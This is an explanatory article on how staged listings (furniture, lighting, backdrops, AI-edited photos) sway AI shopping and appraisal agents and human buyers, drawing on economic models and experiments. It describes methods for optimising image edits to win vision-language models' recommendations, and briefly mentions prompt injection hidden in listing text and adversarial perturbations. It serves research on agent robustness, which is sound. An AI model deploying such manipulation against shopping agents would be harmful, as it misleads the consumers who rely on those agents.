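# Manipulating AI purchasing and appraisal agents through staged presentation

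## How an AI buyer or appraiser reads a listing

AI agents now choose products, estimate what homes and goods are worth, and negotiate prices, working from listings that sellers write, photograph and arrange. For example, the owner of a two-room flat might photograph it once empty and once with a sofa, a made bed and the lamps on. The flat and its asking price are the same both times. A buyer shows the pictures to an AI system and asks what the flat is worth, or whether to buy it or another one. If the answer changes with the furniture, which isn't included in the sale, the owner has influenced the decision without changing the flat. Psychologists and marketing researchers call this a context effect, a change in a choice or valuation caused by an item's surroundings or alternatives rather than by the item itself.

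A shopping agent is an AI system that compares products and recommends or buys one for a user. An appraisal agent is an AI system that estimates what an item or property is worth. Many shopping agents, and the chatbots that people ask for a quick valuation, run on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

### From the page to the decision

AI agents commonly receive a listing in one of two ways. Some open the store's page as a person would and take a screenshot. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) notes in a survey of earlier work that software usually lays labels over the buttons and products so that the model can specify which one to click. Other agents receive a structured data file with separate fields for name, price, rating and description.

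*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test store called ACES that uses the screenshot route in its simplest form. The agent opens a page showing eight products in two rows of four and captures the grid as an image. The model receives the image with a short instruction saying that someone wants a good product of this kind, has no particular requirements, and trusts the agent's judgment. It explains its reasons and calls an "add_to_cart" function, and the experimenters record the choice. There are no further pages to click through, so the test isolates choosing from searching.

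The model receives the price, star rating, photograph, badge and grid position in one picture and weighs them in one pass, so no step separates the facts about a product from their arrangement. Attribute extraction, a proposed defence, would add such a step by putting the facts in a table before the model decides. Replacing the picture with structured data does not remove the effect of arrangement. When Allouah and colleagues gave the models a ranked list of product data without images, the models still favoured some positions over others.

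Models also misread the facts themselves. In one test by Allouah and colleagues, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than its otherwise identical rivals. GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. When one item was 1% cheaper than the rest, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it in more than 63% of trials. Errors fell sharply when the gaps were larger. According to Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, some models treated small differences as insignificant or as display errors. All of these models are at least a year old and newer releases made fewer mistakes, so the rates are a poor guide to how models perform in late 2026. The pattern still matters for staging, because presentation can influence a model's choice most when the model barely registers the difference in facts.

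An appraisal follows similar steps but produces a number. The best-known automated one is the Zestimate, the home value that the American property site Zillow publishes. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, a neural network takes in the home's size, location and room counts, tax records and past sales, and, for a home on the market, its asking price, its description and comparable homes nearby. Half of all Zestimates fall within 1.80% of the final sale price for homes on the market, and within 7.21% for other homes. Zillow attributes the greater accuracy for homes on the market to fresher and fuller information. The seller's side supplies some of that information, including the asking price and the wording of the description.

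### Where people use these agents in late 2026

Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can shop and pay, in the United States in September 2026. Herrera (2026) reports in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up by October, and that Meta's chief executive has named shopping as its top use. Amazon blocked Muse from its store within weeks. In late November the two companies were still negotiating an end to the block, and search results and advertising were major points of dispute.

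The fraud-prevention company Forter tracks orders across its own network of merchants. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts agents' orders between 26 and 30 November at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. In the week of 23 November, Muse placed 53% of agent orders, xAI's Grok 19% and OpenAI's ChatGPT 18%. Agents completed 80% of these orders through the stores' own pages, which were designed for people, up from 15% in early September, before Muse appeared. The other 20% went through commerce protocols, interfaces that give the agent direct access to a store's checkout. These figures describe how agents pay, and they may have found the products another way.

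The growth started from a very small base, with agents placing about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). An analyst in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) says most consumers use AI to find products and track deals, then click "buy" themselves.

Whether a staged listing has to persuade a person as well as an AI depends on which of them makes the final choice. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical model of retail competition, distinguishes an assistant, which shortlists two products for a person to compare, from an agent, which selects the product itself. With an assistant, the listing has to get past the AI and then appeal to the person. With an agent, the AI's choice replaces the person's comparison. The paper assumes that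 the assistant's shortlist always contains the product that is truly best for the consumer, and that agents evaluate options more systematically than people do. Similarly, a marketing professor told Marketplace that bots are "typically more consistent and rational than we humans are". The rating test above is a reason to check that claim by experiment.

AI appraisal is older and more widespread than AI purchasing. Zillow publishes values for more than 120 million homes, and people now get valuations from chatbots too. *How Brokers Are Pivoting Pricing Conversations Amid Rise in AI-Driven Valuations* (Kearns, 2026) quotes brokers whose clients arrive with a figure from ChatGPT, Claude or Zillow's Zestimate. The article draws on three brokers, so it shows that the practice exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

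### Attributes, presentation and what a seller can do

An attribute is a property of the item that the buyer gets, such as size, condition or warranty. Presentation is everything in a listing that can change while the item and the terms of sale stay the same, including furniture, background, lighting, camera angle, wording and the order of the photographs. Staging means arranging presentation to raise an item's appeal or price. For the flat, a rough test is whether something will still be there when the buyer gets the keys, so the boiler counts as an attribute and the sofa as presentation.

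Experimenters need a stricter version of that test. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to make photographs of products, houses, hotels and job candidates more appealing to VLMs. They allowed only edits that passed a function that returns 1 if two images show the same entity and 0 if they do not. Without such a rule, an optimiser could make an image more appealing by swapping in a better product. The rule is still looser than the definition of presentation, because it allows an edit that makes a house's lawn greener, even though the lawn is sold with the house.

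With the flat, a seller can do five quite different things:

- inform truthfully: give the floor area, photograph the damp patch, state the age of the roof;
- stage: bring in furniture, wait for the sun, call the living room "inviting";
- state a falsehood: claim 70 square metres for a flat of 60, or edit the damp out of the photograph;
- plant instructions for the model, which engineers call prompt injection: hide a line in the description that tells any AI system to rank this flat first;
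- perturb an image: add an adversarial perturbation, a small computed change that alters what a model perceives but is hard for people to notice.

Hidden instructions and perturbations target machines and don't influence human visitors. Falsehoods deceive both people and machines, but a land registry or a tape measure can expose them. They can also enter automated appraisals, since Zillow accepts home details from users. Staging is harder to police than any of these because every sentence in a listing can be true and every photograph can show a real room.

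Staging is also hard to tell apart from informing. A bed in the photograph makes the room look pleasant, and it also shows that a double bed fits. A cue, meaning a single element of a listing that may sway the buyer, can likewise do both. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested sentences such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." If that is true, it is some evidence that the product is good, so an agent that gives it weight is not obviously making a mistake. Buecheler and colleagues note that a strong response to such a claim does not by itself show an irrational bias. They also tested pairs of sentences that state one fact in two ways, such as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The information is identical, so any preference for the first wording is an effect of presentation alone.

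An agent therefore cannot protect itself by ignoring everything the seller has arranged. One of the brokers Kearns quotes complains that AI tools rely on historical data and square footage and often overlook layout, views and the quality of a renovation. A buyer who has not visited finds these attributes mainly in the photographs. In 2019 Zillow's *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm* described networks trained on millions of pictures, which could recognise granite countertops and raise the estimate a little. The company's current list of inputs includes the asking price and the description but no photographs.

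### Two formulas

The first formula describes choice. Economists give each option a utility, a number for how attractive it is to the chooser, and add a random part for everything they cannot observe. If the random parts are independent draws from a bell-like but lopsided curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing option $j$ takes the logit form, which *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) traces to Luce (1959) and McFadden (1974):

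$$P(j)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}},\qquad U_j=A_j+S_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the part of utility that comes from attributes and price, and $S_j$ is the part that comes from presentation. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) makes the same split in its simulated agent, with terms for quality and price and a separate term for bias. Allouah and colleagues fitted a version of this utility to choices made by real models, with terms for page position and badges as well as price, rating and number of reviews.

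Suppose two flats are identical, so that $A$ is the same for both and cancels out. With no staging, each wins half the time. Now stage one of them so that its $S$ is 1 and the other's is 0. Its chance becomes

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}}=\frac{2.718}{3.718}\approx 0.73$$

A presentation term of 1 raises a staged flat's chance of being chosen over one otherwise identical rival from 50% to about 73%. Among eight otherwise identical options, it raises that chance from 12.5% to about 28%. If a single rival's attributes make it better by 3 units of utility, the staged flat's chance rises only from about 5% to 12%. Because the same presentation term can produce very different changes in selection share, the fraction of trials in which an agent chooses a given option, percentages from experiments with different sets of options are not directly comparable.

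Measuring a cue's effect in money gives a steadier scale. If utility falls by $b$ times the logarithm of price, a presentation term of 1 offsets a price premium of $e^{1/b}-1$. This is about 22% for an agent with $b=5$ and about 11% for a more price-sensitive agent with $b=10$. Buecheler and colleagues measure this premium directly, by raising the price of the product that has the cue until the agent picks it only half the time, and call it the cue's price-equivalent. A low price-equivalent can therefore mean that the cue is weak or that the agent is very price-sensitive.

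The formula does not determine which influences belong in $A$ and which in $S$. Allouah and colleagues give every product a separate constant, which combines the effects of the product's quality and its photograph because the photograph never changed between trials. Only an experiment that varies the picture and holds the item fixed can separate these effects. The plain logit rule also makes the odds between two options independent of whatever else is on the page, so it cannot account for the effect of a decoy, an extra option that makes a neighbour look better.

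The second formula describes valuation. In the hedonic price equation, the logarithm of price is a weighted sum of attributes:

$$\ln P=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\beta_nx_n+\varepsilon$$

Each $x$ is an attribute, such as floor area or number of bathrooms, each $\beta$ is its weight, and $\varepsilon$ is what the attributes don't explain. Because the left side is a logarithm, weights work as percentages. If a second bathroom has a weight of 0.08, it multiplies the price by $e^{0.08}$, an increase of about 8.3%. The Zestimate's neural network is much more complex than a weighted sum, but Zillow also uses it to estimate how much an additional bedroom or bathroom adds to a home's value.

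The equation has no term for furniture that leaves with the seller, but staging can still raise an appraisal in two ways. The appraiser may in effect add a term for the furniture, valuing the sofa as if it were an attribute of the home. Or the staging may change the appraiser's reading of a real attribute, so that a tired kitchen under good lamps counts as "renovated". In the second case, the estimate can be too high even if the weights are sensible, because one of the $x$'s is wrong. With a weight of 0.05 on "renovated", that misreading adds about $20,500 to a $400,000 home. A table of facts doesn't prevent this error if the model fills it in from the same flattering photograph.

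Presentation can manipulate an agent differently depending on whether it is choosing, appraising or bargaining. A choice depends only on the difference between the options, so when they are close, slightly better presentation can decide the sale. In an appraisal, the agent may have no rival listing to compare against, so any error goes directly into the estimate. The asking price can also act as an anchor, a number seen earlier that pulls a later estimate towards it. In bargaining, the other side responds and can set a new anchor with every offer. Buecheler and colleagues cite simulated negotiations in which seller agents instructed to anchor obtained higher prices.

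## What staging and store atmosphere do to human buyers

*Atmospherics as a Marketing Tool* (1973), by the marketing scholar Philip Kotler, gave the staging of goods its academic name. Kotler defined atmospherics as the design of buying environments to produce emotional effects that make a purchase more likely. He argued that buyers respond to a "total product", of which the shoes or the refrigerator are only a small part. His list of the other parts, which he quotes again in the book chapter *Be a Destination*, includes warranties, financing, packaging, advertising and "pleasantries". A warranty is an attribute of the product because the buyer keeps it after the sale, while pleasantries are presentation because they end with the sale. Kotler didn't need to separate the two, since both help to sell the product.

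He described three functions of atmosphere. It can draw attention to a shop among its neighbours, carry a message about what kind of shop it is and whom it serves, and create affect, meaning feelings that tip a hesitant customer towards buying. All three apply to the two-room flat. A bright first photograph attracts clicks, a good lamp suggests (perhaps correctly) that the owner looks after things, and the made bed helps a viewer feel at home.

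In a physical shop, the goods limit how a seller can present them. Bellman, Johnson and colleagues (2004), in *Designing Marketplaces of the Artificial*, observed that a supermarket package is both the product and most of the information about it. Online, the information is separate from the product, and the seller decides how much to show, in what order and against what background. Bellman and colleagues added that these decisions affect buyers even when the designer makes them without thinking.

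### Music, scent, colour and light

Experiments on store atmosphere produced conflicting results for decades. Some found large effects, while others found none or the reverse. *Calibrating 30 Years of Experimental Research* (Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl, 2017) pooled 66 studies from 1982 to 2016, with 135 effects and 15,621 participants. The experiments compared shoppers' responses with and without background music, with and without a scent, or in warm colours (red, orange, yellow) and cool ones (mostly blue, green and violet). Roschk and colleagues converted each result into a correlation, $r$, between the shopper's surroundings and response, then averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight. By a common convention, an $r$ of 0.10 is small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large.

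| Shopper's response | Music, against none | Scent, against none | Warm colours, against cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.04* | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Pleasure | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03* |
| Satisfaction | 0.23 | 0.18 | −0.25 |
| Behavioural intentions | 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.06* |

Averages with an asterisk do not differ significantly from zero, and most of the others are small. If responses follow a bell curve, an $r$ of 0.13 means that a random shopper from a store with music has a stronger intention to buy or return than a random shopper from a store without it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For scent, the figure is 53%. Roschk and colleagues also adjusted the correlations upward to correct for noisy questionnaires, so the raw differences were smaller.

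Individual results varied widely around the averages, from −0.15 to 0.46 for scent's effect on behavioural intentions. Roschk and colleagues suspected that imaginary shops would inflate the effects, but found no significant difference between experiments in real and fictitious settings. The type of business seemed to matter more. Scent had an average effect on intentions of 0.34 in services and 0.04 in shops, although the services figure comes from only two studies and the difference was only marginally significant. The researchers attribute the difference to customers relying on their surroundings when they have no product to inspect. The same reasoning might explain why colour had a much larger effect on arousal online (0.40) than in shops (0.04), since online shoppers, such as people browsing homes on a phone, cannot touch what they are looking at. That comparison also draws on only a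 handful of studies.

A later meta-analysis, *Beauty in the eyes of the beholder* (Oduro and De Nisco, 2024), looked at design features closer to what a seller can arrange in a photograph. It covered 76 articles from 1980 to 2019 and found average correlations of 0.28 for product display, 0.24 for colour, 0.23 for layout and 0.22 for lighting. These features had a larger effect on behavioural intentions (0.32) than on approach behaviour (0.22) or emotions (0.21). The colour result may be compatible with the earlier finding of almost no effect on intentions, because Roschk and colleagues averaged a signed contrast between warm and cool colours. Their individual studies ranged from −0.29 to 0.30, so colour could matter a good deal in particular shops even though the average was near zero.

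None of these correlations measures the effect on prices paid. Roschk and colleagues grouped actual spending with stated intentions to buy, visit or return, so their 0.13 for music doesn't measure the effect on sales alone. Shops also post fixed prices, so a customer who enjoys the music may stay longer and buy more, but doesn't pay more for the same product. Even converting a correlation with willingness to pay alone into a dollar premium would require knowing how much willingness to pay varies between customers.

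A staged photograph also differs from store music in that it raises the presentation term $S$ for one listing and not its rivals. If music adds the same amount to $S$ for every product in the shop, it cancels out of the logit comparison between any two of them and can only affect whether the shopper buys something or leaves.

### Whether staging raises the price of a home

Home sales are a better test of staging because buyers negotiate the price and the seller usually keeps the furniture. Experiments and sales records give conflicting results.

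Lane, Seiler and Seiler (2015), in *The Impact of Staging Conditions on Residential Real Estate Demand*, ran what they describe as the first study of the question. In March 2012 they gave 820 homebuyers one of six virtual tours of a house, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Home Staging Effect?* (2013). They used professional rendering software to change only the walls (beige or purple) and the furniture (good, ugly or none). Participants then gave their overall impression of the house and the price they would pay. Good furniture and neutral walls improved the impression and made the house seem more livable, but the price participants would pay stayed at roughly $204,000 in every version.

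The purple walls are a slightly awkward case because the buyer does get them. Strictly, they are an attribute of the house, though one the buyer can paint over in a weekend. An estate agent's blog post on the full paper, *Proof That Staging With Rented Furniture And Decor Is a Waste*, reports the researchers' explanation for why prices barely differed: buyers know that they won't keep the furniture and that paint costs little compared with a house.

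The strength of this null result depends on how much the valuations varied. About 137 of the 820 people saw each of the six tours. If individual valuations had a standard deviation of $50,000, the difference between two tours' average valuations would have a standard error of about $6,000, and a 10% premium, about $20,400, would very likely be statistically significant. With a standard deviation of $100,000, the standard error would double, and a premium of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The similar averages across all six versions are still evidence against a large effect in this experiment.

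Thaler and Koch (2023), in *Real Estate Pictures*, got a similar result with students. One group saw photographs of a furnished flat and the other saw the same flat unfurnished, and both estimated the market value of the empty flat. The two groups' estimates did not differ significantly. Thaler and Koch then added or removed the furniture and asked for a second estimate. Students with a weaker preference for furnished pictures did not change their estimates, while those with a stronger preference adjusted theirs by about 11% in favour of the condition they liked. Students also spent longer looking at the furnished flat.

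*Visual Cues and Valuation* (Bhattacharya, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a machine-learning algorithm to detect furniture in listing photographs from 15,777 American home sales. Homes with furniture sold for roughly 10% more than comparable homes without it, and a week faster. That premium is about $35,700 on a $357,000 home, the typical American value the paper cites for late 2022, even though the seller keeps the furniture.

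A gap in sale prices may have causes other than staging. A home may be empty because its owner died, because the owner has moved and is paying for two homes, or because a bank repossessed it. Such sellers may accept less, and the home may have been neglected, which would make the measured gap larger than the effect of staging. The algorithm also detects furniture rather than professional staging, so a family's own worn sofa can put a home in the "staged" group. That could make the gap smaller than the effect of good staging.

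The hedonic equation shows how the second error arises. Add a variable $F$ that is 1 for a furnished home and 0 for an empty one, and a variable $Q$ for condition that the data do not record:

$$\ln P=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n+\gamma F+\delta Q+\varepsilon$$

The true staging effect is $\gamma$. An analyst who has no data on $Q$ will instead estimate

$$\hat\gamma\approx\gamma+\delta\,(\bar Q_{\text{furnished}}-\bar Q_{\text{empty}})$$

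where the bracket is the difference in average condition between furnished and empty homes that otherwise look alike in the data. Suppose $Q$ is 1 for a recently renovated home, renovation has a weight of 0.10, and furnished homes are 40 percentage points more likely to be renovated. The last term is then 0.04. A measured premium of 10%, which is 0.095 on the logarithmic scale, would contain a true staging effect of just under 6%. These inputs are invented, but they are not extreme.

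Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that the ideal experiment would sell two identical houses in the same place, one staged and one empty, but nobody can afford to do this at scale. They propose instead to follow each house through its successive sales and compare those in which it was furnished with those in which it was empty. This controls for location and any permanent quality of the house, but not for changes between sales, such as a new kitchen, and a seller who has just paid for a new kitchen has good reason to stage the house. In the registration for the accompanying experiment, *The Staging Effect during House Sales*, Bhattacharya (2025) described the 10% as a premium that observable house characteristics, location, school districts and market conditions did not explain in cross-sectional comparisons of different houses.

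### What the staging experiment adds

The experiment deals with the confounds by showing the same rooms with and without furniture. Bhattacharya registered a plan to recruit 1,500 American adults with incomes above $40,000 through the online platform Prolific. Each would see three of eight homes: one empty, one with furniture only, and one with furniture and decor. Every home had five photographs, and those of the living room, dining room and main bedroom changed with the treatment. Participants would say what they would hypothetically pay, then guess the actual selling price and the days on the market, with a reward for accuracy.

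In the next task, participants would see one version of a new bedroom, furnished or empty, and estimate its width and length, again for a reward. In the last task, they would choose between two new homes. A third of them would see both homes empty, a third would see only the right-hand home furnished, and a third would see only the left-hand home furnished. Because the furniture switches sides, this task can separate the effect of the furniture from the appeal of either home.

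Bhattacharya and colleagues report that buyers were willing to pay more for the staged homes. The blog post *Staging increases the value of homes on the market and they sell* (New Savanna, 2026) reprints their account of how buyers' perceptions changed. People who saw the furnished room judged it 15 to 20 square feet larger than people who saw it empty did, an error of about 10% of its actual size. Furniture also made them more likely to call the layout practical and the home "well-maintained". Furniture alone had no measurable effect on whether they could imagine living there or would book a visit, but adding decor such as plants, lamps and table settings did.

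One controlled experiment found that staging raises what people say they would pay, and two found no overall effect. Differences in the participants' tasks could explain this. Thaler and Koch asked for the value of an *empty* flat, which comes close to telling participants to disregard the furniture. Lane and colleagues showed each participant one version of one house, with nothing to compare it with. Bhattacharya showed participants three homes with three levels of staging, and the contrast makes the furniture easy to notice.

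The students in Thaler and Koch's experiment fit this reading quite well. Furniture made no overall difference between groups that had each seen one version of a flat, but it mattered to some students once they had seen both. People looking for a home also compare furnished and empty ones on the same evening, though in the laboratory a second picture of the same flat with a sofa in it may have told participants what the researchers were after. The distinction between seeing one version and comparing several also separates appraisal agents from shopping agents.

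The studies also measured different quantities. A sale price can rise even if staging changes nobody's valuation, provided that it brings more people to the door. Bellman and colleagues make the underlying point about online auctions, where the price climbs as the number of bidders grows. Suppose bidders' valuations of a home are spread evenly between $360,000 and $440,000, and the winner pays what the second-highest bidder would have paid. With $n$ bidders the expected price is

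$$360{,}000+80{,}000\times\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With three bidders the price is $400,000, and with five it is about $413,300. The two extra visitors raise the price by 3.3%, even though each person values the home the same as before. The finding that decor makes people more willing to book a visit gives this explanation some support, but Lane and colleagues' design could not have detected an effect of extra visitors. An AI assistant that only draws up a shortlist could raise prices in the same way by sending more buyers to staged homes.

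Staging may also raise sale prices by raising asking prices. The blog post on Lane and colleagues' paper warns that owners of freshly staged homes are tempted to list them for more, which its author thinks usually backfires. But a list price can act as an anchor, so some of the premium in the sales data could come from higher asking prices rather than from the staging itself.

My reading of the balance would be too generous to either side if it ignored the sizes involved.

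Estate agents' survey answers are weak evidence of whether staging affects sales. Florida Realtors' *Staging Boosts Prices, Reduces Time on Market* (2025) reports a national survey in which 29% of agents said staging raised offers by 1% to 10%, and 49% of sellers' agents said they had seen it shorten the time on the market. These are opinions, because an agent who sells a staged home never sees what the same home would have fetched empty that month. Lane and colleagues found that owners and agents expected staging to change what buyers would pay, but it did not do so in their experiment.

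### Backdrops and pictures on a screen

An online seller can change a product's surroundings without changing its picture. Mandel and Johnson (2002), in *When Web Pages Influence Choice*, tested the effect of changing a web page's background. In the sofa version, as described in Human Factors International's *What was that I saw?*, participants first saw a welcome page with either fluffy clouds, meant to suggest comfort, or pennies on green, meant to suggest money. They then chose between a comfortable, expensive sofa and a cheaper one. Of those who saw the clouds, 39.5% chose the cheaper sofa, compared with 49% of those who saw the pennies.

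The participants also divided their reading time differently. Those who had seen clouds spent about 14 seconds on comfort pages and 7 on price pages. Those who had seen pennies spent 14.5 seconds on price and 11.4 on comfort. A group with no themed background also chose the cheaper sofa 49% of the time, so only the clouds seem to have affected which sofa people chose. A test with cars gave similar results. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce many priming effects from that period, which is a reason to treat the exact numbers with caution.

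Both sofas stood behind the same backdrop, so a background that merely added to the appeal of everything on the site would have cancelled out, like the music in the shop. Mandel and Johnson's explanation is that the background makes one attribute focal. In a simple version of the utility formula,

$$U_j=w_{\text{comfort}}\,c_j-w_{\text{price}}\,p_j$$

where $c_j$ is the sofa's comfort and $p_j$ its price, the clouds raise the weight $w_{\text{comfort}}$. That favours the more comfortable sofa even though nothing about either sofa has changed. On the logit scale, the move from 49% to 39.5% is worth about 0.39 units of utility. A seller of good but expensive products could therefore gain from a comfort theme across the whole site, with no special treatment for any one product.

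The best market evidence on listing pictures comes from Zhou and Zhang's *Seeing the Future*. They worked with one of China's largest platforms for resale homes, which introduced a tool that uses AI to generate pictures of how a home might look after renovation. The platform launched the tool in different cities at different times, and the study used these differences in timing to estimate its effect. This method is more convincing than comparing sellers who choose good pictures with sellers who don't. Zhou and Zhang estimate that the tool raised prices per unit of area by about 2.7% and cut time on the market by about 20% for sellers and 10% for buyers.

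The gains were larger for poorly renovated homes, which differ most from their pictures. Changes in sellers' pricing did not explain the results. Zhou and Zhang conclude that the pictures make buyers less uncertain about what a home could become, so that they search less and settle on a valuation sooner.

But buyers were less satisfied after the purchase, while sellers were more satisfied. The drop in buyers' satisfaction suggests that the pictures did more than inform them. Zhou and Zhang attribute it to the stylised images raising expectations too high. The drop was smaller for buyers with high-performing agents, which suggests that a knowledgeable intermediary can correct buyers' expectations without slowing the sale.

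The 2.7% is well below the 10% in the American sales records, but it comes from imagined renovations in China rather than physical furniture in the United States. A city-wide launch might also understate what a single seller can gain, because much of the advantage over the neighbours cancels out when many competing homes get flattering pictures at once. Even so, the Chinese study has the stronger design against hidden differences in quality, and its smaller figure is a reason not to treat 10% as the established effect of staging.

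### Which of these effects a model could share

The error about room size is the easiest to carry over to VLMs. A VLM estimating dimensions from a photograph has to judge scale from what is visible, and familiar objects such as beds are likely cues. It might overestimate the size of a furnished room, as people did, or it might be more accurate with a bed in view than with bare walls. Bhattacharya's bedroom task would work as a test of this with almost no changes.

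Furniture could also help a model identify what a room is for. An empty room with a window might be a study or a small bedroom, but with a bed in it, both software and people can tell it is a bedroom. This is useful if the bed really fits, but with virtual staging it may not, because the seller can draw the furniture at three-quarters of its true size.

Mandel and Johnson's result suggests that a background can change choices in two ways. It changed which information novices looked up, and that changed what they bought, while experts' choices shifted without any such change in search. An agent that opens pages one by one could in principle be affected in either way. A model that receives eight products in a single screenshot does no searching, so the background could change its choice only by directly changing how it weighs price and comfort.

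Emotional attachment has no obvious counterpart in an AI agent, because the agent isn't going to live in the flat. But a model could still learn to add the same premium. Furnished homes sell for more in the American records, whatever the cause, so an appraisal model trained on photographs and sale prices would make better predictions by giving furniture a positive weight. That would be sound as long as furnished homes also tended to be well kept, but an owner who rented a sofa for a neglected flat would get the higher appraisal too.

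## Restaged photographs and the choices of vision-language models

Selling identical homes with and without furniture is too expensive an experiment, but when the buyer is a VLM, researchers can change one photograph and repeat the question as often as they like. Cherep and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Visual Persuasion* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), making more than 1.8 million requests to AI models and producing over 125,000 images.

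The researchers asked models to recommend a product, a house, a hotel or a job candidate, with 100 starting photographs for each task. The products came from 20 popular categories in an Amazon dataset, and the houses were all priced near their dataset's average. The hotel pictures showed rooms and lobbies, and the candidates were computer-generated people. The researchers first ran every photograph through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the editor they later used for the staging. This gave the originals some of the same machine-made polish as the edited versions, so a preference for that polish is a less likely explanation of the results.

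### How the search works

The simplest treatment was a single edit. The editor received the photograph and a short instruction to make the product more appealing to shoppers while keeping the product itself "exactly unchanged". The instructions for houses and hotels set a weaker condition, that the "structure" stay the same.

The researchers then searched for better edits. The search rewrites the text of the editing instruction and leaves the pixels to the editor. For a photograph of the two-room flat, one round would go like this:

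1. A language model proposes an instruction, such as "add warm lamplight and a plant by the window".
2. The editor applies it and returns a new picture.
3. A VLM acting as judge compares the new picture with the current best one, then compares them again in the opposite order. If it picks a different picture the second time, the verdict doesn't count.
4. The winner stays, and the judge's comments on the loser guide the next proposal.

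Formally, the search looks for the instruction $p$ that solves

$$\max_p\;U(x(p))\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(x(p),x_0)=1$$

where $x_0$ is the original photograph, $x(p)$ is the edited one, $U$ is its utility to the judge, and $I$ equals 1 if both pictures show the same thing. The judge never reports $U$ as a number, so the search has to infer it from who wins. Nor did a program compute $I$ during the search. Cherep and colleagues wrote the constraint into the instructions, relied on the editor to obey it, and checked the results afterwards.

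The paper compares three versions of this search, which differ mainly in how they use the judge. In VisualTextGrad, a critic model comments on the editing instruction and another step rewrites the instruction in response. The new instruction replaces the old one even if its picture is worse, because the method never compares the pictures. VisualTextGrad always ran for the full 30 rounds.

VisualFeedbackDescent follows the four steps above. It keeps one champion picture, replaces it only when a challenger wins in both orders, and stops after a run of failed challenges. It took 24.9 rounds on average.

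The researchers' own method, Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO), shows two rival pictures to a panel of three judges, who explain what would have made them choose the loser. The method uses those comments to create three new challengers, and the best enters the next round. It stops when the votes split about evenly, which took 17.4 rounds on average, although each round generates more pictures.

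All three methods used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The researchers then tested the finished pictures on Gemini 3 Flash and eight other models.

### Reading the win rates

Each comparison in the test paired photographs of two different items. A staged photograph of a backpack might be paired with an unedited photograph of another backpack, but never with its own original. The model was asked which of the two it would recommend, and the prompt included no price, description or rating.

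Each version's score is its average chance of winning against the other two versions. Every contest has one winner, and each version takes part in two of the three kinds of contest, so the three scores should add up to about 1.5. If the searched picture always beat both other versions and the single edit always beat the original, the scores would be 1, 0.5 and 0. A gap of 0.25 between the original and the single edit is half as large as it would be in that case.

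The scores for pictures from CVPO, averaged over the four jobs, were:

| Model | Original | Single edit | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL 235B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
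| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Cherep and colleagues report that a single edit produced a gain of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 across jobs and methods. Further searching with CVPO or VisualFeedbackDescent often added another 0.1 to 0.3, while VisualTextGrad sometimes added almost nothing.

The logit formula converts these averages into approximate head-to-head odds. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores fit a presentation term $S$ of about 0.76 for the single edit and 1.27 after the search. A picture with a single edit therefore beats an unedited rival about 68% of the time, while a picture produced by the search beats an unedited rival about 78% of the time and a single edit about 62%. The single edit, which takes only one sentence typed into an image editor, provides more than half of the total gain in utility.

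Two features of the design bias these odds in opposite directions. The competing items vary in appeal, and averaging over strong and weak rivals moves every win rate towards 50%, so $S$ between equally good items is probably larger. The researchers also dropped the cases in which a model changed its answer when the pictures were swapped, which raises the win rates because presentation mattered least in those cases. If a fifth of all pairs were dropped this way and each item in them had a 50% chance of being chosen, including them would lower a 78% win rate to about 72%. A real shopping agent sees one arrangement and has to choose, so the lower figure is closer to what a seller would get.

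All nine models favoured the edited pictures by a wide margin. The edits shifted the choices of Qwen-3-VL and GPT-4o more than those of Gemini 3 Flash, the judge used in the search, so the search was not simply exploiting a quirk of that judge. GPT-5.2's choices shifted less than those of the older GPT-4o, but Gemini 3 Pro's shifted almost as much as those of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, so a stronger model isn't reliably more resistant. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer releases may rank differently.

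### What the winning pictures had in common

To learn what the search had found, the researchers had a VLM describe the differences between each original and its final version. They grouped similar descriptions, had a language model summarise each group, and repeated the process on the summaries until a handful of themes covered all 100 pictures in a set.

The three methods produced much the same themes. The restaged photographs showed products in kitchens, gardens and city streets instead of against white backgrounds, with plants and textiles around them, golden late-afternoon light, and hands or people using them. Houses appeared at twilight with lit windows, trimmed lawns and flowers, and their power lines removed. Hotel scenes now included greenery, velvet chairs, amber lamps and well-dressed guests. Job candidates wore suits, smiled and stood in offices.

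A human photographer would try much of this first. Estate agents have long photographed houses at dusk, and the made bed and lit lamps in the two-room flat are part of the same tradition.

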